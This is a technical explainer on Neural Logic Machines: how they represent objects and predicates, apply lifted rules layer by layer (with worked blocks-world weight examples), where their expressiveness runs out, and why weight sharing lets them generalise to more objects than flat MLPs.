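# Neural Logic Machines and learning rules over objects: how it is done and when it generalises better than other neural networks

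## Objects, predicates and rules: what the method works with

A Neural Logic Machine (NLM) is a neural network that learns rules about objects and the relations between them. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design. The input is a set of facts, such as which block rests on which, and the output is a set of conclusions or an action to take. The network applies the same learned operations to every object, so it can train on a dozen blocks and then run on fifty. It combines neural networks, which learn by adjusting numbers, with inductive logic programming (ILP), which searches for explicit rules that fit a set of examples. It is still an open question how far the learned rules generalise beyond the training cases, and whether they generalise better than what other neural networks learn.

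### A blocks scene in symbols

In a simple example, the objects are three blocks, a, b and c, and the ground, g. Block a rests on b, while b and c rest on the ground. A predicate is a property of an object, or a relation among objects, that is true or false. IsGround(x) is true only when x is g, and On(x, y) is true when x rests directly on y. A predicate's arity is the number of objects it takes, so IsGround has arity 1 and On has arity 2.

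The letters x and y are variables, which stand for any object. Putting particular objects in their place gives a definite statement such as On(a, b), which is a fact if it is true. Doing this for every combination of objects gives the predicate's grounding, a table of truth values. (The word has nothing to do with the ground under the blocks.) Here is the grounding of On, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

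| On(x, y) | y = g | y = a | y = b | y = c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = g | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = a | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| x = b | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| x = c | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Dong and colleagues leave out the diagonal and put any relation between an object and itself into a separate predicate of arity 1. With m objects the table then has m(m − 1) entries, which is 12 for the four objects here and 2,550 for fifty blocks and the ground. An NLM also allows values between 0 and 1, which Dong and colleagues interpret as probabilities.

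A description of the scene would list only three facts about On. The nine zeros come from the closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the list counts as false. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, note that ILP usually makes this assumption too. This keeps descriptions short, but omissions can cause errors. For example, if the description leaves out a block on top of c, c counts as free.

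### Rules, and what makes them lifted

A rule has a conclusion, the head, on the left of an arrow and conditions, the body, on the right. These five, close to the ones Dong and colleagues use, settle which moves are possible:

```
Clear(x)        ← for all y: not On(y, x)
Moveable(x)     ← not IsGround(x) and Clear(x)
Placeable(x)    ← IsGround(x)
Placeable(x)    ← Clear(x)
ValidMove(x, y) ← Moveable(x) and Placeable(y)
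```

Columns a and c of the table hold only zeros, so by the first rule a and c are clear. Both are therefore moveable, and a block can go on g, a or c. This gives four valid moves between distinct objects, one of which (c to the ground) changes nothing.

"For all", written ∀, means that a condition holds for every object. "There exists", written ∃, means that it holds for at least one. In a finite table, ∀ combines the entries along a row or column with "and", and ∃ combines them with "or". Written rules often omit both symbols. By convention, a variable in the head is read as "for all", and a variable that appears only in the body is read as "there exists".

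None of the five rules names a block, and this is what makes them lifted. Compare a rule that does name blocks:

```
Moveable(a) ← not On(b, a) and not On(c, a)
```

The rule for the named blocks a, b and c gives the right answer in this three-block scene. If a fourth block, d, is placed on top of a, the rule still concludes, wrongly, that a can move, and it gives no answer about d. The fact Moveable(a) is even narrower, since it holds for only one block in one arrangement. The lifted rule covers d without any change.

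Many rules of interest are Horn clauses. In the form that matters here, a Horn clause has one conclusion and a body of conditions joined by "and", none of them negated. Two such clauses define what it is for one object to be somewhere above another:

```
Above(x, y) ← On(x, y)
Above(x, z) ← On(x, y) and Above(y, z)
```

Forward chaining derives the consequences of these rules. It starts from the known facts, applies every rule wherever the body is true, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the scene, round one yields Above(a, b), Above(b, g) and Above(c, g). Round two adds Above(a, g), and round three adds nothing. With a tower of ten blocks, establishing that the top block is above the ground takes ten rounds. Dong and colleagues prove that an NLM can reproduce forward chaining for Horn clauses that do not refer back to themselves, within limits set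 by its number of layers and its largest arity. The second Above rule refers back to itself, so a network can only carry it out for a fixed number of rounds.

The rules for Clear and Moveable contain "not", so they are not Horn clauses. Under the closed-world assumption, a new fact can therefore cancel an old conclusion, which never happens with Horn clauses alone. For example, Moveable(c) no longer follows once On(d, c) is added.

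### Learning the rules by search

Forward chaining derives conclusions from rules, and ILP does the reverse. In Cropper and Dumančić's formulation, the learner receives background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. It must return rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one.

Suppose the target is Placeable, and the background holds the groundings of IsGround, On and Clear. The positive examples are Placeable(g), Placeable(a) and Placeable(c), and the negative example is Placeable(b). The rule Placeable(x) ← On(x, y) fails because it includes b, which rests on something. Placeable(x) ← IsGround(x) misses a and c, and Placeable(x) ← Clear(x) misses the ground, g. Together, these last two rules cover every positive example and exclude b. They hold for any number of blocks, though the learner saw only four examples. More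 than one rule can also fit a small sample. If the target were Moveable, Clear(x) alone would fit this scene just as well as the longer rule above, because the ground has blocks on it and so is not clear.

The trouble is the number of candidates. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, derive an upper bound. Let there be h predicates allowed in heads and p in bodies, with arity at most a, and let each rule use at most v variables and m body conditions. The number of possible rules R, and the number N of rule sets with at most n rules, are then

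$$R = h\,v^{a}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\binom{p\,v^{a}}{i}, \qquad N=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\binom{R}{j}.$$

For Placeable, h is 1, p is 3 and a is 2. Allowing three variables and three conditions gives 9 × 3,303 = 29,727 possible rules, and about 442 million sets of one or two rules. Allowing a third rule raises the bound to about 4.4 trillion. The bound is loose because it treats IsGround and Clear as if they took two objects. Counting them correctly reduces the 442 million to about 1.5 million, many of which differ only in the names of their variables. The bigger problem is how fast the bound grows as rules are added. Dong and colleagues' handwritten definition of which blocks should move to reach a target arrangement takes nine rules over twelve input relations. Even under the much tighter limits of the Placeable example, nine rules give a bound of about 5 × 10³⁴.

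ILP systems narrow the search by restricting the form of the rules, for example with a template P(x, y) ← Q(x, z) and R(z, y) in which the learner only has to choose the predicates. They also prune. For example, when a rule set implies a negative example, Cropper and Morel's system discards every more general rule set without testing it. Their first two experiments involved spaces of roughly 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ rules. A person has to choose the restrictions and the background predicates, and a bad choice can exclude the right answer. Without Clear in the background, the learner cannot write the second Placeable rule as it stands and would need predicate invention, which *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) defines as a solution containing a predicate symbol found in neither the background nor the examples. An NLM also learns its intermediate predicates, but by adjusting weights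 instead of searching through symbols.

### The neural networks in the comparison

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the most basic kind of neural network. It takes a fixed-length list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this in the next layer with new weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the nonlinear functions are piecewise linear, the network divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. An MLP that reads the whole blocks scene at once needs 16 inputs, four for IsGround and twelve for On. A fourth block raises that to 25, and the trained network cannot accept the extra nine numbers.

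In a graph neural network (GNN), each object is a node with its own list of numbers, and links join related nodes. In every round a node collects messages from its neighbours, adds them up and updates its own list:

$$h_i \leftarrow f\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j \in N(i)} g(h_j)\Big)$$

Here h_i is node i's list, N(i) is the set of its neighbours, and f and g are small networks that all nodes share. No weight is specific to a particular block, so a GNN can also run on larger scenes than those it was trained on. Dong and colleagues argue that most such networks handle only nodes and pairwise links, while some rules depend on three objects at once.

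A reinforcement-learning policy maps the current situation to a choice of action. It is trained without examples of the right action. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In the blocks task of Dong and colleagues, the network computes a score s(x, y) for every possible Move(x, y), and the probability of each move is proportional to exp s(x, y). The policy is rewarded only when the blocks match the target. An unstructured neural policy takes a fixed-length vector or an image as input and has no built-in representation of objects or relations.

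### The dispute over systematicity

Researchers have long argued about whether neural networks can learn rules of this kind at all. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. They argued that a mind that builds both thoughts from the same parts has this property by default, but that nothing in a neural network as such guarantees it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, recount that Paul Smolensky, a leading opponent, accepted the problem and proposed a special class of networks that bind each item to its role. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Aizawa replied that symbols made of reusable parts do not guarantee systematicity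 either. An NLM largely avoids this dispute because its designers built in much of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn said was missing. It receives objects and predicates already separated, and it uses the same weights for On(a, b) as for On(b, a).

### Three kinds of transfer

A claim that a network "generalises" can mean at least three things, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

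Generalisation can mean working with more objects, which is called size generalisation. If ten blocks sit side by side on the ground instead of three, the columns of the On table are longer, but the rule for Clear is the same and takes the same number of steps.

Generalising can also mean handling new combinations of familiar kinds of object, even if the number of objects stays the same. If the blocks have colours, training might include red on blue and blue on green but never red on green. In a driving task, a network might train on some scenes with ambulances and others with pedestrians, then be tested on scenes with both. It may fail if it has relied on patterns that only happened to hold in the training examples.

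The third meaning is longer chains of reasoning, which may be needed even when the number of objects stays the same. For example, working out Above from On takes one round of forward chaining when ten blocks are in ten separate piles, but ten rounds when they are in one tower.

Experiments on language show that a network can do well on some tests and badly on others. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on many small invented languages whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. It answered 82.4% of new instructions correctly, while people answered 80.7%. On answers longer than any in the study examples, it scored 77.8% and people scored 72.5%. Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested a variant of the network on 100 further instructions,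 under every pairing of words with colours. It got the same 51 right and the same 25 wrong every time. It failed more sharply on lengths outside its training. It had been trained on rules with outputs of two to eight circles, and could learn a word meaning "repeat" for any number in that range, but not one meaning "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once".

The original NLM tests mostly test whether the network generalises to more objects, rather than to longer chains of inference. In the path-finding task, Dong and colleagues trained on graphs of at most 12 nodes and tested on graphs of 50, but they kept the start and target four steps apart in the tests, when training had allowed up to five. The blocks test also mainly adds objects, although fifty blocks make taller towers than twelve and took the network 84 moves on average, against 12 for ten blocks. The network chooses each move afresh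 from the current state, and the input already includes, for every pair of objects, which one is higher and whether the two are in the same column. A single "there exists" is therefore enough to find a misplaced block anywhere below a given block, however tall the tower. If the input had contained only On, the fifty-block test would also have tested longer chains.

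## Building the network: how a Neural Logic Machine applies rules

An NLM starts from the groundings of the input predicates and computes new groundings from them, one layer at a time. In the blocks scene, the inputs are the tables for On and IsGround, and the output could be a table for Moveable. Training sets the weights of the small networks that compute each new table, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The connections between the tables are fixed and imitate the parts of a logical rule.

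### Tables grouped by arity

Dong and colleagues store predicates as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A predicate of arity 0 is a single number describing the whole scene, such as whether every block is in its target position. Over m objects, a predicate of arity 1 is a list of m numbers, one of arity 2 is a table of m(m − 1) numbers, and one of arity 3 is a block of m(m − 1)(m − 2) numbers. With the four objects g, a, b and c, these arrays have 1, 4, 12 and 24 entries for arities 0 to 3. Dong and colleagues stack all predicates of the same arity along an extra dimension to form one group.

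The input facts are normally exactly 0 or 1, and the network computes values in between. It is safer to read these values as degrees of confidence than as probabilities. For example, an NLM computes "there exists" by taking the largest value. If two independent statements each have a probability of 0.5, the largest value is 0.5, but the probability that at least one is true is 0.75.

Because an NLM's tables have no diagonal, two variables in a table never stand for the same object, whereas in ordinary logic they may unless the rule forbids it. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a node with several red neighbours as one that has a red neighbour y and a red neighbour z, with the condition that y is not z. In a table over three distinct objects, that condition holds automatically. But if a rule should also cover the case where y and z are the same object, the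 network has to get that case from a separate predicate of lower arity.

### One layer, step by step

Each layer has one computing unit for every arity from 0 to the breadth B. The unit for arity r uses the previous layer's predicates of arity r − 1, r and r + 1. The layer first converts those of arity r − 1 and r + 1 to arity r, so that they all have the same number of arguments.

Expansion gives a predicate an extra argument that doesn't affect its value. For example, it turns Moveable(x) into a table over pairs, where the entry for (x, y) is Moveable(x) for every y.

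Reduction removes the last argument. For each x, it takes the maximum of p(x, y) over all y to represent "there exists a y" and the minimum to represent "for all y". Each table of arity r + 1 yields two tables of arity r. The arrays in Dong and colleagues' sample code still have a diagonal, which the program overwrites with 0 before taking a maximum and with 1 before taking a minimum, so it never affects the result.

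In the permutation step, the layer copies every table once for each order of its arguments, which gives two copies for arity 2 and six for arity 3. It needs these copies because a conclusion about x and y may depend on On(y, x) as well as on On(x, y).

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks*, write these operations out entry by entry. With maximum and minimum as the ways of reducing, they are:

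$$\mathrm{Expand}(T)[v_1,\dots,v_r]=T[v_1,\dots,v_{r-1}]$$

$$\mathrm{Reduce}(T)[v_1,\dots,v_r]=\Big(\max_{v_{r+1}}T[v_1,\dots,v_{r+1}],\ \min_{v_{r+1}}T[v_1,\dots,v_{r+1}]\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{Permute}(T)[v_1,\dots,v_r]=\mathrm{Concat}_{\pi}\,T[v_{\pi(1)},\dots,v_{\pi(r)}]$$

Here π runs over all orders of the r arguments, and Concat places the resulting numbers side by side.

Now let O with subscript i and superscript (r) stand for the predicates of arity r that layer i produces. Dong and colleagues split the layer's work in two. The inter-group computation collects and aligns the three neighbouring groups:

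$$I_i^{(r)}=\mathrm{Concat}\Big(\mathrm{Expand}\big(O_{i-1}^{(r-1)}\big),\ O_{i-1}^{(r)},\ \mathrm{Reduce}\big(O_{i-1}^{(r+1)}\big)\Big)$$

The intra-group computation then combines the aligned predicates into new ones:

$$O_i^{(r)}=\sigma\Big(\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Permute}(I_i^{(r)});\,\theta_i^{(r)}\big)\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The MLP is a small network with weights θ, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For arity 2, the MLP takes as input everything the layer has collected about (x, y) and (y, x), and outputs the values of the new predicates for (x, y). The network's rules are lifted because the MLP is applied to every pair separately with the same θ.

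If the previous layer has C(r) predicates of arity r, the aligned input holds

$$C(r-1)+C(r)+2\,C(r+1)$$

predicates, the 2 coming from the maximum and the minimum. The lowest group has nothing to expand and the highest has nothing to reduce, so they drop those terms. Permutation then multiplies the width by the number of argument orders, r!.

These networks are tiny by the standards of modern machine learning. Dong and colleagues gave the MLPs no hidden layer in any of their experiments, so each new predicate is computed with one weighted sum and one sigmoid. They used eight new predicates per group. In a layer of breadth 2 whose predecessor also has eight predicates per group, the unit for arity 0 takes 24 numbers as input, the unit for arity 1 takes 32, and the unit for arity 2 takes 16 in each of two orders, which makes 32. With eight outputs per unit and a constant term for every output,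 the layer has 728 trainable numbers, regardless of how many objects there are.

A layer outputs only the predicates it computes, so a fact such as IsGround can be lost before the third or fourth layer. A layer can preserve the fact by using one of its eight outputs to copy it. Alternatively, a residual link can append the input predicates of each arity to the output predicates of the same arity. The original facts then reach every layer unchanged, but the next layer has more inputs. Dong and colleagues used residual links in five of their thirteen tasks, including sorting, path-finding and the blocks world. The eight networks without them all had four layers. He and colleagues extend this idea by building a shared stack of NLM layers and letting the final layer for each task read predicates from every depth of the stack.

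### Which blocks can move: a worked example

In the running scene, a rests on b, and b and c rest on the ground. The task is to compute two of the earlier rules:

```
Clear(x)    ← for all y: not On(y, x)
Moveable(x) ← not IsGround(x) and Clear(x)
```

The rule for Clear has "for all", so it needs a reduction. But reduction removes the last argument, and in On(x, y) the last argument is the thing underneath. Reducing On directly gives "x rests on something" (true of a, b and c) and "x rests on everything" (true of nothing). Negating On first doesn't help either, because the minimum of "not On(x, y)" over y is true only of the ground, which rests on nothing.

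So the arguments have to be swapped before the reduction. Dong and colleagues present Clear as a single application of their reduction rule, but in their formulas a layer reduces before it permutes. The swap therefore has to happen in the previous layer, where the same unit can also apply the "not".

In layer 1, the unit for arity 2 reads four numbers for each pair: IsGround(x), On(x, y), IsGround(y) and On(y, x). The IsGround values come from expansion, and the last two numbers come from permutation. One output can ignore the first three and compute a predicate that means "y does not rest on x":

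$$\mathrm{NotUnder}(x,y)=\sigma\big(5-10\cdot\mathrm{On}(y,x)\big)$$

If y is on x, the sum is −5 and the sigmoid gives 0.007. Otherwise the sum is 5 and it gives 0.993. Rounded to two places, the new table is:

| NotUnder(x, y) | y = g | y = a | y = b | y = c | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = g | – | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x = a | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| x = b | 0.99 | 0.01 | – | 0.99 | 0.01 |
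| x = c | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |

The last column is Clear(x). Layer 2 computes it during reduction, before its own weights come into play, so the unit for arity 1 can use Clear in the same layer. A residual link supplies IsGround. What remains is an "and" with one negated condition:

$$\mathrm{Moveable}(x)=\sigma\big(10\cdot\mathrm{Clear}(x)-10\cdot\mathrm{IsGround}(x)-5\big)$$

| Object | Clear | IsGround | Weighted sum | Moveable |
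|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.01 | 1 | −14.93 | 0.00 |
| a | 0.99 | 0 | 4.93 | 0.99 |
| b | 0.01 | 0 | −4.93 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.99 | 0 | 4.93 | 0.99 |

Blocks a and c can move, as they should.

The weights follow a method that predates NLMs by a quarter of a century. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik translated handwritten rules into networks and then trained the networks on examples. For a conjunction, they gave every positive condition a weight of w and every negated condition a weight of −w, and set the threshold at (P − ½)w, where P is the number of positive conditions. The sum then exceeds the threshold only if every positive condition is true and every negated one is false. For a disjunction, every weight is w and the threshold is w/2, so one true condition is enough.

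Towell and Shavlik found that w = 4 worked well, but it would be too small in a deep NLM because the sigmoid never returns exactly 0 or 1. If successive layers copy a true fact with w = 4, its value falls to 0.88, 0.82, 0.78 and then 0.76, and keeps falling towards 0.5, where true and false can't be told apart. With w = 10 it stays at 0.99. Training has to produce weights that are large enough, although a residual link avoids the problem for the original facts.

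Some rules need no swap. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021), which describes a close relative of the NLM, works through a similar scene with On and Top as inputs. Top marks the objects, other than the floor, that have nothing on them. The paper defines a block with something on top of it as an object that is not Top and that rests on something. "Rests on something" is the maximum of On(x, y) over y, so one layer is enough.

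The remaining rules from the blocks scene fit into one more layer. Placeable(x) holds if x is the ground or is clear. This is a disjunction of two predicates that layer 2 already has, so a second output of the same unit can compute it:

$$\mathrm{Placeable}(x)=\sigma\big(10\cdot\mathrm{Clear}(x)+10\cdot\mathrm{IsGround}(x)-5\big)$$

ValidMove(x, y) needs Moveable for x and Placeable for y. Layer 3 expands both to pairs, permutation provides Placeable(y), and the unit for arity 2 combines them:

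$$\mathrm{ValidMove}(x,y)=\sigma\big(10\cdot\mathrm{Moveable}(x)+10\cdot\mathrm{Placeable}(y)-15\big)$$

The four valid moves (a to g, a to c, c to g and c to a) score 0.99, and no other pair scores above 0.01. The five written rules take three layers because rules that don't depend on each other can share a layer.

### Adding a block

Adding a fourth block, d, on top of a expands the table for On from 12 entries to 20. One of the new entries, On(d, a), is 1.

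In layer 1, the row for a gains an entry, NotUnder(a, d), with the value 0.01. The minimum of the row drops from 0.99 to 0.01, so a is no longer clear, and its Moveable score also drops to 0.01. Block d gets its own row, where every entry is 0.99, so d is clear and can move. The rows for g, b and c each gain an entry of 0.99, which doesn't change their minimums.

None of the weights has changed. The unit that computes NotUnder still has four weights and a constant, but it now runs 20 times instead of 12.

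This example shows that suitable weights exist and that they work for any number of blocks. It does not show that training on small scenes will find them, because a unit with other weights could fit every training scene and still fail on larger ones.

### From scores to actions

To predict a property, such as whether a person has a sister, Dong and colleagues pass the last layer's predicates of arity 1 through one more linear layer. To predict a relation, they do the same with the predicates of arity 2. In the decision tasks, they get the action scores from the last layer's predicates.

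In Dong and colleagues' blocks world, the input contains both the current scene and the target scene, so each block appears twice, as two separate objects. The input relations compare every pair of objects by scene, by identity number and by each of two coordinates. Each comparison has three possible outcomes, which makes twelve relations. Dong and colleagues built the matching of each block's two copies into the network by hand, although the network could work it out from these relations. After the last layer, they join the predicates of each block in the current scene to those of its counterpart in the target scene, and a further layer uses the joined predicates to score the possible moves. So in their hardest task, some of the structure that holds for any number of blocks came from the designers rather than from training.

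### Rules with a hidden middle variable

Many rules link two objects through a third that the conclusion doesn't mention. For example, x is two levels above z if x rests on some y that rests on z:

```
TwoAbove(x, z) ← On(x, y) and On(y, z)
```

To check whether a suitable y exists, the network has to look at three objects at once. In their proof about Horn clauses, Dong and colleagues construct such a rule in these steps:

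1. Expand both conditions until they cover all the variables in the body. On(x, y) and On(y, z) become tables over x, y and z.
2. Combine them with "and", and use permutation to put the hidden variable last. The result is a helper predicate T(x, z, y), which is true when x is on y and y is on z.
3. Reduce with the maximum, which removes y and leaves TwoAbove(x, z).
4. If the conclusion mentions a variable that the body doesn't, add it by expansion.

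In the scene with four objects, T has 24 entries. Only T(a, g, b) is true, because a rests on b and b rests on the ground. For the pair (a, g), the hidden variable could be b or c. The entry for b is 0.99, and the entry for c is 0.01 because a does not rest on c. The pair gets the maximum of the two, 0.99. The other eleven pairs all get 0.01.

The clause needs two layers. In layer 1, the unit for arity 3 receives On in expanded form, and permutation gives it all six versions, from On(x, y) to On(z, y). A single sigmoid with two weights of 10 and a constant of −15 then computes T. Layer 2 reduces T, and its unit for arity 2 passes the result on. The breadth has to be at least 3, even though the input and output only concern pairs.

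The rule for several red neighbours has two hidden variables, so it needs two reductions, and each layer can remove only one argument. Layer 1 can compute "x is connected to y and y is red". Layer 2 expands this to three objects and combines it with a copy whose arguments are rearranged, giving "y and z are both red neighbours of x". Layers 3 and 4 then remove y and z.

To chain several clauses, Dong and colleagues sort them so that each one uses only conclusions from earlier ones, and stack one small NLM per clause. They give the heads different names when two clauses have the same one, as the two for Placeable do, and add another NLM that joins them with "or". The proof assumes that the network has as many layers, as large a breadth and as many predicates per layer as the clauses require. It shows that some setting of the weights can apply the clauses, but doesn't guarantee that training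 will reach that setting.

### What a single unit cannot compute

A unit without a hidden layer adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. It can represent any "and" or "or" of conditions, negated or not, as well as rules of the form "at least three of these five".

It isn't enough for "exactly one of p and q", the exclusive-or. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the constant is b, and the output counts as true when the sum is positive. The four cases require

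$$b<0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b<0.$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Subtracting w₁ + w₂ + b, which is negative, leaves b > 0. This contradicts the first condition, so no choice of weights works.

A single unit with two inputs can represent 14 of the 16 possible functions, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With three inputs it can represent 104 of 256, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536, which is less than 3%. Many of the functions it cannot represent are of no interest, but some are very ordinary rules. Towell and Shavlik describe a conclusion that follows either from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If one unit takes all seven conditions as inputs, any threshold low enough to accept both sets will also accept some mixture, such as 1, 3, 4 and 7. They solved this by giving each set of conditions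 its own intermediate unit.

In an NLM, the next layer can do that job. Suppose the blocks are red or blue, and the network needs to know whether x and y differ in colour. This is an exclusive-or of Red(x) and Red(y). One layer can compute a helper predicate, "x is red and y is not":

$$\mathrm{OnlyFirstRed}(x,y)=\sigma\big(10\cdot\mathrm{Red}(x)-10\cdot\mathrm{Red}(y)-5\big)$$

In the next layer, permuting the arguments gives both OnlyFirstRed(x, y) and OnlyFirstRed(y, x), and an "or" of the two gives the answer. Because of the permutation, one helper predicate is enough for both directions.

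Alternatively, a hidden layer inside the MLP would let one NLM layer handle both stages. Dong and colleagues preferred to keep the MLPs shallow. They describe this restriction as a form of regularisation, a limit on complexity that pushes training towards simple rules. However, complicated conditions then require more layers, and the number of layers also limits the number of deduction steps.

### What the network lacks

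The most serious omission is recursion. An NLM has no loop, so each round of a rule that refers to itself, such as the second rule for Above, needs its own layers, and the designer chooses the number of layers before training. Dong and colleagues leave such rules to future work.

Luo and colleagues describe a version that uses the same weights in every layer, so a single layer can run repeatedly, and the number of repetitions can depend on the number of objects. For a fixed number of layers, sharing weights does not reduce what the network can represent. They show that D different layers of width W can become one layer of width (D + 1)(W + 1) that runs D times. The wide layer has D + 1 compartments, each with room for one layer's output and a flag. In each repetition, the flag on a finished compartment allows the next one to fill. For example, four layers of width 8 would become one layer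 of width 45 that runs four times.

With repeated layers, computing Above takes about two layers per round, one to combine On(x, y) with Above(y, z) and one to remove y and add the pairs from On. A tower of ten blocks therefore requires applying the same weights roughly twenty times. Small errors have more chances to build up over these repetitions, so the truth values have to stay close to 0 and 1 throughout.

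NLMs also lack function symbols. In full first-order logic, a rule can refer to "the successor of x" and so build 1 from 0, 2 from 1, and so on without end. An NLM follows the restrictions of Datalog, a logic language in which rules can only mention variables and existing objects. Zimmer and colleagues define even numbers under that restriction: zero is even, and x is even if some even y lies two steps away by the relation Succ. Every number needs its own row in the tables, so the network can only reason about listed numbers. The definition also refers to itself, so a standard NLM could only apply it up to some fixed number.

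The input also has to be symbolic. Dong and colleagues give blood pressure as an example of a measurement that isn't a true-or-false predicate, and leave networks that take real-valued inputs to later work.

Finally, a trained NLM contains no written rules, only weights. The weights in the worked example are easy to read because they were chosen to match a rule, with zeros for everything irrelevant. Nothing in training pushes the weights towards such tidy values. A unit for arity 2 in a layer of breadth 3 reads 64 inputs, and after training it can give some weight to all of them. A useful concept can also be spread over several predicates, none of which means anything by itself. Zimmer and colleagues say these units prevent an NLM from providing an interpretable solution, and they replace them with logical operations that people can read. Because there were no written rules to check, Dong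 and colleagues had to estimate their networks' accuracy by running them on random samples. Other researchers still use the design. He and colleagues call NLMs the most widely used benchmark in later work, and they build their own system from NLM layers.

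## Judging whether to expect transfer: why shared rules carry over to new objects

With the right weights, an NLM can handle an extra block without any change to the network, as the example with block d showed. This ability comes from features of its design, which anyone can check for before training a network. The same features explain why a plain MLP given the same facts as input lacks this advantage.

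### What stays the same when objects are added

The unit for pairs uses the same weights for every ordered pair of objects, so a scene with twelve objects gives it 132 cases to learn from. Correcting an error on one pair changes how the unit processes the other 131, as well as pairs in scenes the network has never seen.

The names of the objects make no difference either. None of the steps in a layer (expansion, reduction, permutation and the small MLPs) depends on which object comes first in the table. If F is the whole network, T its input tables and π a renaming of the objects, then

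$$F(\pi\cdot T)=\pi\cdot F(T).$$

Renaming the objects and then running the network gives the same result as running it first and renaming afterwards, a property called equivariance. The drawback is that two objects with exactly the same facts always get the same score. If blocks d and e both stand alone on the ground and the target doesn't distinguish between them, an NLM cannot score one above the other. The blocks-world policy can still pick one because it draws its moves at random.

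Finally, the numbers stay in the same range as scenes grow, because the largest and smallest of any set of values between 0 and 1 are also between 0 and 1. If a unit has 32 inputs, each either true or false, they can form at most 2³² combinations (about 4.3 billion) in a scene of any size. A larger scene can only cause trouble by producing a combination that was missing from training. For example, if every object has one colour, an object needs three others around it to have a red, a blue and a green neighbour, so those three inputs are never true together in training scenes of three objects.

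### The same facts in a flat vector

An MLP that reads the whole scene at once has none of these properties. *LogiCity* (2024) provides a good example. It is a driving simulator in which a program steers one agent to its goal without breaking traffic rules. Its easiest setting has seven predicates of arity 1, two of arity 2, and room for five agents, which makes

$$7\times 5+2\times 5^2=85$$

inputs. (The 25 includes each agent's relation to itself.) Zeros fill the empty slots when fewer than five agents are in view, and the simulator drops any agents beyond the fifth.

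One of the simulator's illustrative rules is to stop for a nearby ambulance. With the relations available in the easiest setting, a similar rule would be:

```
Stop(x) ← IsAmbulance(y) and CollidingClose(x, y)
```

CollidingClose(x, y) means that x is about to collide with y. The agent under control is always in slot 1, so the MLP has to learn four separate rules without variables:

```
Stop(1) ← IsAmbulance(2) and CollidingClose(1, 2)
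Stop(1) ← IsAmbulance(3) and CollidingClose(1, 3)
Stop(1) ← IsAmbulance(4) and CollidingClose(1, 4)
Stop(1) ← IsAmbulance(5) and CollidingClose(1, 5)
```

When a network has separate input weights for each slot, training the weights for one slot doesn't train those for another. In gradient training, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. If slot 5 never holds an ambulance during training, IsAmbulance(5) is always 0, so its weights stay at their random starting values. An NLM needs only one condition, σ(10·IsAmbulance(y) + 10·CollidingClose(x, y) − 15), followed by a maximum over y. An ambulance in slot 2 therefore trains the same two weights that slot 5 will use.

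Shuffling the slots during training fixes the problem of the untrained slot. With slot 1 kept in place, the other four can be ordered in 24 ways, and ambulances will appear in all four if the program moves each agent's relations along with its properties. But the MLP still has to fit four copies of the rule, which will agree only approximately. It also can't handle a sixth agent, because it has no weights for the extra inputs. (In LogiCity itself, an NLM would not receive the sixth agent either, because the simulator removes it from the input.) Shuffling also only rearranges scenes already in the data, so if no training scene has both an ambulance and a police car, no shuffled scene will have both. An NLM's training data would have the same gap.

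### Marcus's argument and the replies to it

The untrained slot is an example of a problem that Gary Marcus described in 1998. If a network represents each item by its own adjustable numbers, he argued, it cannot extend a rule about all items to items outside the range of its training. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones. A person would guess the rule at once, but the network learns to output 0 as the last digit because that digit is always 0 in training, so it copies 1111 as 1110.

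Rocha and colleagues apply the argument to networks that learn a vector for each person in a family tree. Training adjusts the vectors so that adding a "parent" vector to Alice's gives a result close to Bob's, and adding it to Bob's gives a result close to Charlie's. The network can then estimate who is whose grandparent within that family. It has no vectors for David, Eve and Frank, who belong to another family, so it cannot do the same for them.

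There are constructive replies, which Rocha and colleagues accept. Smolensky showed that a network can bind items to roles by multiplying each role's vector by its item's vector and adding up the resulting tables. Multiplying the sum by a role's vector recovers its item, provided the role vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1. This also works for new items. Webb and colleagues built a network called ESBN, whose memory has one column for abstract keys and another for perceptual input. The part that learns the rule handles only the keys and a measure of how well items match. ESBN applied rules such as "same or different" to new items almost perfectly, although these tasks did not require chains of several steps. GraIL, by Teru and colleagues, labels each node by its position relative to the two nodes whose relation is being predicted, instead of giving each node its own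 vector, and it works on entirely new graphs.

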